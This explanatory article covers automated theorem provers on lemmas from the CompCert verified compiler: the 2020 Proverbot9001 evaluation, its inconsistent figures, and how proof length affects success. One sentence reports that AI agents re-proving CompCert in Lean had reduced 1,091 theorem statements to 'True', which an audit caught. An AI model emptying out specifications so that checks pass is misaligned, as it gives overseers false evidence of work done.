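# How often automated tools prove lemmas from the CompCert verified compiler

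## CompCert's lemmas and what it means to prove one automatically

CompCert is a compiler for the C programming language, meant for software on which lives or costly missions depend. Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute INRIA, and colleagues have proved mathematically that the assembly code it generates behaves as the source program does, which no other production compiler can match. They wrote the proof in Coq, a proof assistant: a program that helps a person build a formal proof and then checks every step of it. (Coq's developers have since renamed it Rocq.)

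CompCert's proof consists of thousands of lemmas, and since 2020 researchers have used some of them to measure how well software writes proofs unaided. They give a tool the statement of a lemma, the tool searches until it finds a proof or reaches a limit, and Coq checks the result. The success rate is the number of lemmas proved divided by the number counted. Its meaning depends heavily on which lemmas are counted, because some have one-line proofs and others have proofs that fill a screen or more.

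### From C to assembly

Ordinary compilers sometimes turn a correct program into an incorrect executable. CompCert's manual cites Xuejun Yang and colleagues, who spent two and a half years testing compilers on random C programs and reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point. By early 2011, however, six CPU-years of testing had found no such error in the development version of CompCert.

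The theorem behind that record is roughly that if the compiler translates any source program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the compiled code improves on one of the behaviours the source program allows. Observable behaviour includes input and output, accesses to variables marked volatile, and whether and how the program ends, but not running time or memory use. The wording "improves on" is needed because the compiled code may carry on sensibly where the source program has undefined behaviour, that is, where it does something to which C gives no meaning.

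The theorem covers compilation from the syntax tree of the C program to the syntax tree of the assembly code. It doesn't cover preprocessing, assembling or linking. According to the manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are verified.

Between the two ends lie eight intermediate languages, each a little closer to the machine. In the version 3.16 listing (CompCert, 2025), the first pass removes side effects from expressions and fixes the order of evaluation. Later passes choose machine operations, build a control-flow graph, inline functions, propagate constants, allocate registers, lay out the stack and finally emit assembly. The manual lists 15 passes, but the chain in *Module Compiler*, the file that joins the passes together, has 21 entries, some optional and one (a renumbering of the graph) listed twice.

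Each language has a formal semantics, a precise definition of the steps a program can take and the events those steps produce. Each pass has a theorem, usually a forward simulation. To prove one, a person picks a relation between states of the source program and states of the translated program, then shows that whenever the source takes a step, the translated program can match it with the same observable events and reach a related state. Simulations compose, so those for the individual passes combine into one simulation from C to assembly. This shows that the compiled program can reproduce what the source does, but the user needs the converse, that the source allows everything the compiled program does. The proof can derive the converse from the forward simulation because the assembly language is deterministic.

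The final theorem, `transf_c_program_correct`, has a one-line proof that applies two earlier theorems. Those depend on the theorems for the compiler passes, which in turn depend on layers of smaller lemmas. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents re-prove the whole compiler core in Lean, another proof assistant. They counted 149,038 lines of Coq in the 154 modules involved and listed 4,908 proofs to rebuild.

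### What the lemmas are about

Arithmetic is at the bottom. Division is slow on most processors, so the compiler replaces division by a constant with a multiplication and a shift, and somebody has to prove that the answers agree. The lemma `Zdiv_mul_pos` in CompCert's *Module SelectDivproof*, which Leroy took from a 1994 paper by Granlund and Montgomery, does this for numbers n from 0 up to 2^N − 1. If the constant m satisfies

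2^(N+l) ≤ m·d ≤ 2^(N+l) + 2^l

then n divided by d equals m·n divided by 2^(N+l), both rounded down. With N = 8, d = 3 and l = 1, the choice m = 171 works, since 513 lies between 512 and 514. So for any n below 256, a third of n is 171n/512, rounded down. Nothing in the lemma mentions C or compilers.

The next layer concerns values and memory. In an early definition hosted by IRISA, a French computing laboratory, a value is a machine integer, a floating-point number, a pointer or `Vundef`, which represents an arbitrary bit pattern such as the content of an uninitialised variable. Later versions have two sizes of integer and two of float, making six kinds of value. Programs act on memory by loading, storing, allocating and freeing. Two lemmas from CompCert's *Module Memory* serve as examples. By `load_store_same`, a load from the address just written returns the stored value, adjusted to the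 size of the memory chunk. By `load_store_other`, a store doesn't change the result of a load from a different block or from a range that doesn't overlap. The first follows in one line from a more general lemma, while the second takes 19 commands, which split the proof on whether the access is valid and whether the two blocks are the same.

Other lemmas are about what expressions in a given language mean. `eval_builtin_2`, in CompCert's *Module SplitLongproof*, states that if two argument expressions evaluate to two values, and a built-in function returns a certain result on those values, then the expression that calls the function with those arguments evaluates to that result. A reader would find this obvious, but it still has to be proved in Coq, mostly by applying the rules of the semantics one after another.

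Many of CompCert's lemmas concern instruction selection, the pass that picks machine operations. CertiKOS's *Library compcert.x86.SelectOp* gives the example of x + 1, which can use a processor's "immediate add" instruction. On the PowerPC, a right shift followed by a mask can become a single rotate-and-mask instruction. The compiler builds such expressions with functions called smart constructors, and each constructor has a lemma that the more efficient expression still computes the right value. `eval_add` is one of the harder lemmas, with a dozen cases, because the addition constructor looks for constants and symbol addresses in both arguments and regroups the sum.

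The last group is the simulation proofs. The renumbering pass gives new numbers to the nodes of the control-flow graph. CompCert's `Renumberproof` module has a helper lemma, `functions_translated`: if looking up a function value in the original program finds f, then the same lookup in the translated program finds the translation of f. The main theorem of the pass uses lemmas like this one, and its proof has to match up every kind of step the program can take. An evaluation that counts theorems gives `load_store_same` the same weight as the correctness theorem of an entire pass.

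### Obligations, tactics and the kernel

A proof in Coq starts with an obligation, which is a goal and the hypotheses available to prove it. Tactics transform the obligation. For example, `intros` moves assumptions from the goal into the hypotheses, `unfold` replaces a name with its definition, and `destruct` splits a proof into cases. A tactic with its arguments is a proof command, and the sequence of commands is the proof script.

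One command can produce several obligations. *Module Compiler* contains a remark, `forward_simulation_identity`, that any program simulates itself. After `intros`, the script applies a general lemma about simulations, with equality as the relation between states. Coq then replaces the goal with four smaller obligations, concerning the public symbols, the initial states, the final states and the steps in between. The script proves each in one line and, with no obligations left, ends with `Qed`.

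At `Qed`, Coq passes the proof term, a formal object built by the tactics, to the kernel. The kernel is a comparatively small program that checks the term against the statement by the rules of Coq's logic. Only the kernel needs to be trusted. A tactic may have bugs, and a neural network may suggest mostly nonsensical tactics, but the kernel rejects any invalid proof that results. Nobody therefore has to judge whether each step of an automated prover's proof follows, as they would with a proof written in English, and anyone with a copy of Coq can repeat the check.

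The kernel does not check whether a statement means what its author intended. Wang and colleagues' agents first translated CompCert's definitions and theorem statements, and the translation compiled. An audit then found that 1,091 of the statements had been reduced to `True`, which can be proved in one step and carries no information. A subtler mistake is possible if the formal definition of C or of the assembly language differs from the real language. The theorem still holds, but it applies to a different language. CompCert also assumes a few logical axioms, such as the law of excluded middle, which the kernel accepts without proof.

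Most tests of automated proving on CompCert are fairly safe from this problem, because CompCert's developers wrote the lemma statements and the tool may not change them. The problem matters much more when the tool also writes the statements.

### A search for a proof of `eval_mulhs`

`eval_mulhs` belongs to the instruction-selection family. The operation `mulhs` multiplies two signed 32-bit integers and keeps the upper half of the 64-bit product. As CompCert's *Module SelectOpproof* has it, the lemma reads `binary_constructor_sound mulhs Val.mulhs`, which is opaque until one unfolds the definition:

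- Suppose expression a evaluates to x and expression b evaluates to y.
- Then there is a value v such that the expression `mulhs a b` evaluates to v, and v is either equal to `Val.mulhs x y` or more defined than it.

`Val.mulhs` is the mathematical specification, and `mulhs` is the function that builds the expression. "More defined" allows v to be any value when the specification gives `Vundef`.

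The human proof has four commands, which unfold `mulhs`, unfold the definition of soundness, introduce the hypotheses and call `TrivialExists`. CompCert's developers wrote this last tactic specifically for this file. It supplies `Val.mulhs x y` as the value v, then proves that the expression evaluates to it and that the comparison holds.

The same lemma serves as the worked example in Sanchez-Stern, Alhessi and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Correctness Proofs with Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced the proof-search tool Proverbot9001. The tool contains neural networks trained on existing proofs. Given the current proof state, they score possible commands by how likely each is to come next. At the start of `eval_mulhs` the three top-scoring commands are:

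- `econstructor`, which applies a rule from the definition of the goal and leaves blanks to fill in later
- `eauto`, Coq's built-in search through known hints
- `unfold binary_constructor_sound`

Proverbot9001 runs all three, which yields three new proof states. It can predict three more commands in each, so if every command succeeds and nothing else limits the tree, there are nine states after two commands, 27 after three and 729 after six. The tool searches this tree depth first, following the most likely command as far as it can before backing up to try the next. It stops when it finds a complete proof.

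The search abandons many branches early because they make no progress. For instance, `eauto` leaves the goal unchanged when it fails to prove it. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues turned this into a general rule. They count one obligation as at least as hard as another if their goals are identical and the first has no hypothesis that the second lacks. One proof state is at least as hard as another if, for every obligation in the second, the first contains one at least as hard. The search cuts a branch whenever a command leads to a state at least as hard as one earlier in the history. This loses little, because a proof from the harder state would generally have worked from the earlier one, with fewer commands.

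A tool's proof need not resemble the human one. Proverbot9001's developers also published the output of a November 2019 run over Leroy's *Correctness of instruction selection for operators* (2019), an x86 version of the same file. In that output, the proof of `eval_mulhs` is about ninety commands long. It splits on the six kinds of value that x might be and, in five of those cases, on the eight forms that expression b might take, then closes nearly every case with `intros` and `TrivialExists`. None of the splitting was necessary, but the proof still counts as one success, as the four-command version would.

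### What a tool sees and what it is spared

A tool that learns from existing proofs could memorise them. If its training data included the human proof of `eval_mulhs`, it could reproduce those four commands from memory, which would reveal little about whether it can prove lemmas that nobody has proved yet. So researchers train on one part of CompCert and test on another. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues trained on 162 files and took their 501 test theorems from 13 others.

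Splitting training and test data by file is stricter than splitting theorems at random. `eval_mulhs` has an unsigned twin in the same file, `eval_mulhu`, whose proof is the same apart from one name. A random split could put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Splitting by file still leaves some resemblance between the two sets, because CompCert's developers reuse patterns across files. For example, the module `SplitLongproof` contains its own copy of the definition of `binary_constructor_sound`.

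The researchers withhold only the proof of the test theorem. The definitions and lemmas that come before it remain available, as they were to the person who wrote the original proof. Those earlier lemmas can help a lot. For example, `eval_negint` covers integer negation, and negating x is the same as subtracting x from zero. The human proof therefore unfolds a definition or two and applies `eval_subimm`, an earlier lemma in the same file about subtraction from a constant. By default, Proverbot9001 considers lemmas from earlier in the current file as possible arguments for its commands.

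A tool in this position has to find that `eval_subimm` applies, but it doesn't have to work out that such a lemma would be useful, state it correctly and prove it first. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report that writing and verifying CompCert took six person-years. Some of that effort went into finding definitions and intermediate lemmas that made the later proofs manageable, though nobody has measured how much. A test on ready-made statements leaves out this work.

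## The 2020 evaluation on 501 held-out theorems

Proverbot9001 proved 97 of the 501 test theorems, or 19.36%. The count rose to 138 when Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also ran CoqHammer after every command. CoqHammer is an existing tool that passes goals to external automatic provers. Other researchers later ran their own tools on the same theorems, so any oddity in this test also affects their results.

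### The 162 training files and the 13 test files

The developers assigned 90% of the files to training and 10% to testing, then removed test files without proofs. The file counts are consistent with an original pool of 180, split into 162 for training and 18 for testing, of which five presumably had no proofs. The remaining 13 test files contain about 39 theorems each on average.

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues don't name the 13 files, give the version of CompCert or explain how they divided the files. The README for the Proverbot9001 code doesn't give this information either, but the code is public, so the list may be recoverable from it. The file with `eval_mulhs` may have been one of the 13, since the developers used that lemma as their worked example and published a run over the x86 version of the file, but this is a guess.

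The missing names matter because CompCert's files differ so much. One file may consist of short lemmas about smart constructors and another of the simulation proof for a whole pass. With only 13 files, one or two of either kind could shift the percentage noticeably, and readers can't tell whether the selected files happened to be easy. If the 501 theorems were independent random draws, the 95% interval around 19.36% would run from about 16% to 23%. But neighbouring theorems in a file can often be proved with the same technique, so the real uncertainty is larger.

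A 90/10 split also leaves no third group of files for comparing designs. In the extended version of the paper, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues say they tried alternatives during development, including several ways of representing terms, various features, and models such as nearest-neighbour methods, support vector machines and other neural networks. They don't say which theorems they used to choose among them. If they used the 13 test files, the design they chose probably suits those files a little better than it would suit new ones.

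### Predicting one command

Proverbot9001 builds a proof command in two parts. One neural network scores the tactics, and a second scores possible arguments for each of the highest-scoring tactics.

The tactic predictor works from four facts about the proof state:

- the first symbol of the goal
- the tactic that ran just before
- the first symbol of the hypothesis whose text most resembles the goal
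- a score for how close that resemblance is

The tool's input doesn't include the rest of the goal, so at the start of a proof, its input for `eval_mulhs` is almost the same as for the unsigned version, `eval_mulhu`, since both goals begin with `binary_constructor_sound`. The developers chose features that mimic the rules of thumb of people who write Coq proofs. For instance, someone who has just run `induction` will often want `intros` or `simpl` next, largely regardless of the theorem.

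The predictor also has a small vocabulary that distinguishes the 50 most common previous tactics and the 100 most common first symbols. It turns the features into a vector of 128 numbers, passes this through a network three layers deep and 128 nodes wide, and outputs a probability for each tactic.

The argument predictor considers three kinds of argument: a symbol in the goal, the name of a hypothesis, and the name of an earlier lemma. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time while keeping a running state, scores each symbol in the goal. Another gives each hypothesis or lemma a single score based on its statement. The scores depend on the tactic. For the goal `not (eq x y)` and the tactic `unfold`, the symbol `not` should score highly, which produces the command `unfold not`. With a different tactic, a hypothesis might score highest.

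Each command has at most one argument. This is a minor restriction, because a command such as `unfold a, b` does the same thing as `unfold a` followed by `unfold b`.

The tool takes the highest-scoring tactics and the highest-scoring arguments for each, then ranks each complete command by the product of its two scores. Suppose (with invented numbers) that `apply` has a probability of 0.5 and `unfold` 0.3, but the best argument for `apply` scores 2 and the best one for `unfold` scores 8. The products are 1.0 and 2.4, so the tool tries the `unfold` command first, even though `apply` is the more probable tactic.

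This works only if an argument score of 8 means roughly the same thing for every tactic, so Proverbot9001 doesn't rescale the scores to sum to one within each tactic. Rescaling would give a tactic with no sensible argument the same total as a tactic with an obvious one. The developers also train the argument predictor on the tactics that the tactic predictor proposes, including wrong ones, rather than only on the tactic the human used. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues came to regard the choice of argument as the main decision and the tactic predictor as mostly a way to narrow the options.

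Both networks learn from 153,402 examples, each a step in a human proof from the 162 training files. Training makes 20 passes over these examples, adjusting the weights to make the human's choice more probable.

The networks are fairly poor at predicting the human's commands. The test proofs contain 13,203 commands after the rewriting described below, and the top prediction matches the human's command exactly in 3,784 cases, or 28.66%. The top prediction has the right tactic 32% of the time, and 89% of those predictions also have the right argument. As Sanchez-Stern and colleagues point out, the 89% overstates how well the networks predict arguments, because many common tactics take none. The human's command is among the top three predictions 38.93% of the time.

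If Proverbot9001 had to reproduce a four-command human proof from its top three predictions, with an independent 39% chance at each step, it would succeed about once in 43 attempts. It does much better because any valid proof counts. In one case, the human wrote `destruct (find_symbol ge id)`. Proverbot9001 can't produce an argument that is a whole expression, but it wrote `destruct find_symbol`, which had the same effect.

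### Rewriting compound commands

Experienced Coq users like to combine several steps into one command. A semicolon between two commands makes Coq run the second on every obligation the first produces, so a single line can prove dozens of cases. Such lines are convenient to write but hard for a network to predict, because it would have to guess the entire combination at once.

The developers therefore preprocess the training proofs. Their program unrolls a semicolon chain into a sequence of commands, repeating the second command for each obligation. It turns `now` followed by a tactic into that tactic followed by `easy`, and it splits up multi-argument commands like the `unfold` above. It also splits `rewrite ... by ...` into a rewrite and a separate command for the side condition. The resulting proofs are longer, but they consist of simple steps that Proverbot9001 can learn from and produce.

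When obligations share an existential variable, a blank that Coq fills in later, unrolling a semicolon command into a plain sequence may change what it does. The developers exclude any semicolon command they can't unroll from the training data. Wrappers such as `try` change how a command behaves when it fails, so the program treats `try eauto` as a separate tactic.

To measure what the rewriting contributes, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues turned it off and discarded every training command that didn't fit the one-argument format. The tool then proved 78 of the 501 theorems (15.57%), about a fifth fewer than the 97 it proved with the rewriting on.

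The paper gives the search width for the run without rewriting as the default of 5. Search width is the number of commands the tool tries at each proof state. Elsewhere in the paper the default is 3, and the 97 proofs come from a width of 3. The 5 may be a slip. If the run without rewriting did use the wider search, it had an advantage, and rewriting probably adds more than 19 theorems.

### Searching for a whole proof

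With its main settings, Proverbot9001 tries three commands at each state and allows a search depth of six. Because of how it counts depth, a proof can be much longer than six commands, and the published proof of `eval_mulhs` has about ninety.

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues give the proof `induction n. eauto. simpl.` as an example. The first command splits the theorem into a base case and an inductive case, `eauto` proves the base case, and `simpl` proves the inductive one. The script has three commands, but each case uses only two of them, `induction n` and the command that proves that case.

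The tool keeps track with a fuel counter. With a depth limit of two, the search starts with two units. `induction n` uses one and `eauto` uses the other. Because `eauto` completes an obligation, the tool returns the one unit spent on completing it. The search then uses that unit for `simpl`, which finishes the proof. The straight-line proof `intros. simpl. eauto.` gets no fuel back along the way, so the search can't find it at the same limit. Proverbot9001 can therefore find very long proofs if they branch into many shallow cases, as the ninety-command proof does.

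Once the tool has proved an obligation, it also discards every other attempt at it. Ordinary backtracking might get stuck on the inductive case and go back to look for a second proof of the base case, which would usually be useless. The shortcut relies on the assumption that one proof of an obligation is as good as another. That assumption can fail when obligations share an existential variable, because the first proof may give the variable a value that makes the next obligation impossible to prove. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues consider such cases rare and report that they hadn't been an issue in the proofs they had worked with.

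The search cuts off any state that is at least as hard as an earlier one, so it doesn't use fuel on commands that change nothing, such as `simpl` on a goal with nothing to simplify.

### Results with and without CoqHammer

The developers compared their tool with CoqHammer and with the neural prover from CoqGym, a collection of Coq proofs and software for training on them that Kaiyu Yang and Jia Deng had released in 2019. The bar chart in the extended version by Sanchez-Stern and colleagues gives these counts:

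| Configuration | Theorems proved | Share of 501 |
|---|---|---|
| CoqGym's prover | 23 | 4.6% |
| CoqHammer, called once on the original goal | 37 | 7.4% |
| CoqGym's prover with CoqHammer | 48 | 9.6% |
| Proverbot9001 | 97 | 19.4% |
| Proverbot9001 or CoqGym's prover | 100 | 20.0% |
| Proverbot9001 with CoqHammer | 138 | 27.5% |
| Either of them, each with CoqHammer | 142 | 28.3% |

CoqHammer sends the goal to four external provers (Z3, CVC4, Vampire and E) and also tries a general-purpose tactic inside Coq. The 37 theorems are those it proves in a single call on the original statement. In the combined runs, it is called after every command, so the neural tool can start a proof and CoqHammer can finish it.

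Combining Proverbot9001 with CoqHammer seems to prove theorems that neither tool proves alone. Their separate totals add up to 134, but the combination proves 138, so at least four theorems required both tools. The true number is probably higher, because two tools that each prove mainly easy theorems tend to prove some of the same ones. The counts show no such effect for CoqGym's prover. It proves 23 theorems alone and CoqHammer proves 37, while the combination proves 48, fewer than the sum of 60.

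The 138 proofs cover 28% of the 501 test theorems, and the tool had trained on human proofs from the other 162 files. In their summary of results, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues loosely describe the proofs as covering 28% of the theorem statements in CompCert.

They also call Proverbot9001 and CoqGym's prover complementary, since each proves theorems that the other can't. This is true, but CoqGym's prover adds little. Of the 23 theorems it proved, 20 were among the 97 that Proverbot9001 proved, so it adds only three. When both provers also use the hammer, it adds four. In either case, running CoqGym's prover alongside Proverbot9001 raises the share of theorems proved by less than one percentage point.

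### The comparison with CoqGym's prover

To make the comparison fairer to CoqGym, the older system, the developers trained it with both its original procedure and their own, and reported the better result. They also included runs with CoqHammer, which CoqGym's designers meant people to use with it.

The arguments each tool can produce plausibly explain part of the gap. CoqGym's prover can give a tactic the name of a hypothesis, a number from 1 to 4, or a quantified variable picked at random from the goal. It can't name an arbitrary symbol in the goal, so it can't produce the command `unfold binary_constructor_sound`. This presumably lowers its success rate on CompCert, where statements are often wrapped in definitions like this one. CoqGym's prover also doesn't use the previous tactic, and it trains on unmodified semicolon commands even though it can't generate them.

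The two systems differ in all of these ways at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference matters. However, rewriting compound commands can't be the main reason for the gap, because Proverbot9001 still proved 78 theorems without it, more than three times as many as CoqGym's prover.

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two incompatible figures for CoqGym's prover with CoqHammer. The chart and the main text both give 48 theorems. But Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also write that Proverbot9001 without the hammer proves 39 more theorems than CoqGym's prover with it, an improvement of 67%. Since Proverbot9001 proves 97 theorems without the hammer, both numbers imply a baseline of 58. With a baseline of 48, the difference would be 49 theorems and the improvement 102%.

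The same split runs through the other comparisons:

- "2.4X", in the summary of results, is 138 divided by 58.
- "2.88X" is 138 divided by 48.
- "2.96X" is 142 divided by 48.

The most likely explanation for this discrepancy is that the count for CoqGym's prover changed late in the writing, perhaps after a rerun or a correction, and some sentences kept the old value. A single typo can't explain it, because the paper uses each number to calculate other figures. An old Proverbot9001 result can't explain it either, because the figures based on 58 already use 97 and 138. The extended version and the other full version of the paper contain the same discrepancy, so comparing them doesn't settle which number is right.

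The count of 48 is better supported because it is the only one stated directly. With the hammer in both tools, Proverbot9001 proves 2.9 times as many theorems as the other tool if 48 is correct, and 2.4 times as many if 58 is.

There is a smaller mismatch in the runs without the hammer. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues say their tool proved nearly four times as many theorems as CoqGym's, but the counts are 97 and 23, a ratio of 4.2. "Nearly" would be right only if CoqGym's prover had proved at least 25 theorems. This error, if it is one, slightly understates their own tool's performance.

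### CompCert training on other projects

In a further experiment the developers took the networks trained on CompCert and, without retraining them, ran the tool on three other Coq projects. None of these runs used CoqHammer. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues report the following:

- `concat`, a library of category theory: 91 of 514 theorems, or 17.7%
- `float`, a formalisation of floating-point numbers: 100 of 742, or 13.48%
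- `zfc`, a formalisation of set theory: 41 of 241, or 17.01%

Together, that's 232 of 1,497, or 15.5%, against 19.36% on CompCert. The drop is surprisingly small, given that the networks weren't trained on proofs from any of the three projects and that CompCert has its own tactics, such as `TrivialExists`, which don't exist in a category theory library. This suggests that much of what the networks learned is general Coq technique (introduce the hypotheses, unfold the definition at the front of the goal, try `eauto`) with little connection to compilers.

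The developers conclude that the tool effectively transfers its training from one project to another, and could therefore help from the first day of a new one. The second claim seems right, since a tool that proves one theorem in six with no local training could save some work. The claim about transfer needs a comparison that they don't report. Theorems in `concat` may be easier than those in CompCert, in which case the tool could prove a similar percentage even if its training had become less useful. A run with networks trained on `concat` itself would show how much worse the tool does when trained on another project, and a run that always tried the most common tactics would show how much that training helps. Without either run, the 17.7% could reflect good transfer or a large number of theorems that almost any sensible search could prove.

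### From 79 theorems to 97

The Proverbot9001 website offers an extended version of the paper and notes that a short one appeared at MAPL 2020, a workshop on machine learning and programming languages. The abstract of the 2019 version gives a success rate of 15.77%, which is 79 of 501 theorems. By 2020 the rate was 19.36%, or 97 of 501. Both percentages fit the same set of theorems, so the developers apparently gained 18 proofs by improving the tool between versions. The lack of a separate set of files for development is a bit more worrying as a result, because they knew their score on these theorems while they were still changing the design.

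The figure of 97 itself looks reliable. It appears in the text, the chart and the appendix, and independent breakdowns add up to it. For example, Sanchez-Stern and colleagues count 31 proofs shorter than the human-written one, 53 longer and 13 the same length.

Other sentences in the paper still have the old numbers. One says that 7 of the solved theorems, "out of 79 solved", had human proofs of more than ten commands. Just before that, the paper reports solving 89 theorems with human proofs of ten commands or fewer, which leaves 8 longer ones out of the 97 solved. The appendix gives the accuracy of single predictions as 26.77% with the rewriting and 16.32% without it, but elsewhere gives the accuracy with the rewriting as 28.66%.

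Sanchez-Stern and colleagues define a "prediction domain", the commands that Proverbot9001 can produce, as those whose argument is a hypothesis or a symbol in the goal. They count 79 test theorems whose human proofs stay within this domain, and the tool proves 48 of them. It proves 97 theorems in total. The human proofs of the other 49 use at least one command outside the domain, so the tool must have found different proofs.

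But the definition omits earlier lemmas, which the tool accepts as arguments by default, and the counts for single commands are inconsistent with it. Of the 3,784 commands that the tool predicts correctly, only 3,210 lie inside the domain, so the other 574 are commands that, by this definition, it can't predict. The definition probably dates from a version of the tool without lemma arguments. If so, more than 79 of the human proofs used only commands that the tool can predict, and fewer than 49 of its successes required a different proof from the human one.

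## Which lemmas were proved and which resisted

Proverbot9001 mostly proved theorems that people had proved in a few commands. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues break down the 97 successes from the run without CoqHammer by the length of the human proof:

| Human proof | Theorems | Proved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 commands or fewer | 256 | 89 | 35% |
| More than 10 commands | 245 | 8 | 3% |
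| All | 501 | 97 | 19% |

The figure of 8 is 97 minus 89. The paper gives 7, but that goes with its older total of 79. The difference hardly matters, because with so few successes the underlying rate for longer proofs could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.

If the figure of 7 was right for the older version of the tool, that version proved 72 theorems with short human proofs and 7 with longer ones. The later version proved 89 and 8. The net gain of 18 theorems therefore consists of 17 with short proofs and one with a longer proof, so the developers' improvements hardly helped with longer proofs.

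The tool also failed on 167 of the 256 lemmas with short proofs. These 167 lemmas make up 41% of all its failures, so proof length can't be the only factor.

### The same tool on another mix of theorems

Suppose someone ran Proverbot9001, unchanged, on a test where 80% of the theorems had short human proofs. At the rates in the table (34.8% and 3.3% before rounding), the score would be

0.8 × 34.8% + 0.2 × 3.3% ≈ 28%

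With only 30% short proofs it would be

0.3 × 34.8% + 0.7 × 3.3% ≈ 13%

Each ten-point increase in the percentage of proofs that are short raises the score by about three points. Increasing that percentage from the actual 51% to 80% would raise the score about as much as adding CoqHammer did. This calculation simplifies by assuming fixed success rates for short and longer proofs. A one-command proof and a ten-command proof both count as short, but they are unlikely to be equally hard.

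Proofs in the 13 CompCert test files averaged about a sixth fewer steps than those in the training files. *ProofWala* (Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later system trained on both Coq and Lean, reused the 2020 split and reported 6,199 proof steps from the 501 test theorems and 80,288 from 5,440 training theorems, or 12.4 and 14.8 steps per theorem. A few very long proofs can raise an average a lot, so these figures don't establish the share of short proofs, but they make it unlikely that the test set was drastically easier.

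Other tools show the same dependence on length. In *Rango*, Thompson, Saavedra and colleagues (2024) compared their tool of the same name, which is built on a language model, with Proverbot9001 and Tactician (which reuses tactics from similar proof states). They used CoqStoq, a benchmark of 10,396 theorems from 12 Coq projects, with more than half of the theorems from CompCert. Success fell sharply for all three tools as the human proof got longer, and length was the strongest predictor of Rango's success that they found. The median human proof had three tactics for the 1,252 theorems that every tool proved.

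Much stronger systems also succeed less often when the human proof is longer, though the drop appears at greater lengths. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAIN*, tested an agent in which a language model searches the project's files, edits a whole proof script and revises it in response to Coq's errors. They ran it ten times on each of 100 theorems sampled from CoqStoq. The agent succeeded in 95.7% of attempts where the human proof had at most 30 steps and in 51.8% where the proof was longer. The second figure is rough because only 11 theorems had proofs of more than 30 steps.

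The overall rate was about 91% because the other 89 theorems make up most of the sample. The same agent would score about 74% on a test split evenly between the two groups. About 92% of theorems in the full benchmark have human proofs of 30 steps or fewer, so a tool could in principle score about 92% without proving any theorem with a longer human proof.

Zhou and colleagues also cite a prover for seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. The prover succeeded on 77% of theorems on average, but on only about 20% of the 393 whose human proofs were longer than ten lines.

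### How a search fails

Longer proofs give the search more chances to fail, which could explain most of the drop from 35% to 3%. If each command in the human proof has the same independent chance of stopping the search, and the short proofs average five commands (an assumption, since Sanchez-Stern and colleagues give no average), a 35% success rate implies an 81% chance of getting past each command. The chance of getting past twenty commands is then 0.81 to the twentieth power, or 1.5%, which is in the same range as the observed 3%. The model is crude because the tool can find a different proof, but it shows that the drop doesn't require a sudden increase in difficulty at ten commands.

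Sanchez-Stern and colleagues also plot histograms of human proof length that divide the failures into two classes. In some failed searches, the tool reached the depth limit of six on at least one branch, leaving some states unexplored. In the others, the tool had nothing left to try because every branch had ended before the limit without producing a proof. They give no totals for the two classes in the text.

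A search that runs out of options is the easier kind to interpret, because a higher depth limit would have changed nothing. A branch ends if Coq rejects all three commands tried at a state, or if they lead only to states at least as hard as earlier ones. If every branch ends like this, the tool needed a command that ranked fourth or lower, or one that it couldn't write at all. (More rarely, the first proof of an obligation may have filled in a shared variable badly.)

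The depth-limit class is much less informative. A deeper search might have found proofs of these theorems, as stated in the text, but the histogram captions go too far in blaming the limit for every failure. A tool can keep splitting a variable into cases or unfolding definitions until it reaches the limit. One such useless branch puts a theorem in this class, even if the commands the tool would predict come nowhere close to a proof. The tool did find more proofs when the developers raised the limit, so some theorems in the class did need a deeper search, but the histograms don't show how many.

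Recording every attempted command would give better evidence about the cause. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this for four other Coq tools on CoqGym's test projects in *Understanding and Improving Automated Proof Synthesis for Interactive Theorem Provers*. They sorted the attempts into those Coq rejected, those it accepted but that only repeated an earlier goal, and those that made progress. Failed searches needed many more attempts per step than successful ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to models that give high probabilities to commands ending in errors or repetition. The first few steps also took the most attempts, which suggests that starting a proof is harder than continuing one.

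If Proverbot9001 behaves similarly, its limit of three commands per state does the most harm at the start of a proof. This is an extrapolation, since Zhang and colleagues had no search logs for Proverbot9001 and didn't use CompCert.

### A long proof with short branches

Among the 97 lemmas Proverbot9001 proved, the longest human proof has 25 commands, or 256 when linearised (rewritten as a plain sequence of single commands). Proverbot9001's proof of the same lemma has 267 commands, although the proof of each obligation could be at most six commands deep.

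Such a proof has to split repeatedly into cases, and there must be at least 45 if each ends within six commands of the start. The human author presumably handled many of them at once, using semicolons to run the same commands on each. For the tool, the theorem amounted to dozens of small problems that it could solve.

A short human proof can also exceed Proverbot9001's search depth. CompCert's `val_inject_compose`, which Thompson and colleagues reproduce, concerns values that correspond when a compiler pass rearranges memory. If v1 corresponds to v2 under one rearrangement, and v2 to v3 under another, then v1 corresponds to v3 under the two combined. The human proof counts as short, with nine commands. But in the case of pointers, the last obligation takes nine steps from start to finish: `intros`, two inversions, `econstructor` and five more commands about the pointer's offset. At a depth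 of six, Proverbot9001 can't find this proof as written and would need a shorter one.

For this kind of search, the longest chain of commands on any one obligation should therefore predict success better than the total number of commands. Sanchez-Stern and colleagues don't break down their results by longest chain.

### Commands the tool can and can't write

The tool also proved a larger share of the theorems whose human proofs used only commands that Sanchez-Stern and colleagues count as within its reach. It proved 48 of these 79 test theorems (61%), compared with 49 of the other 422 (12%).

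Both figures need some caution, because the count of 79 ignores lemma arguments and is probably too low. It also matches the number of theorems that the older version proved. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the wrong total.

The gap between 61% and 12% seems to be partly due to proof length. By the same definition, 8,178 of the 13,203 linearised commands in the test proofs (62%) are within reach. If commands were within reach independently of one another, about 9% of five-command proofs and less than 1% of ten-command proofs would consist entirely of such commands. So nearly all of the 79 theorems probably have short proofs.

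If they all do, the human proofs of the remaining 177 short theorems each contain at least one command that the tool couldn't produce. The tool proved 41 of these theorems, or 23%, which is still far below 61%. On these assumptions, both length and the type of command matter, and in 136 of the 167 failures on short proofs, the tool couldn't have copied the human proof.

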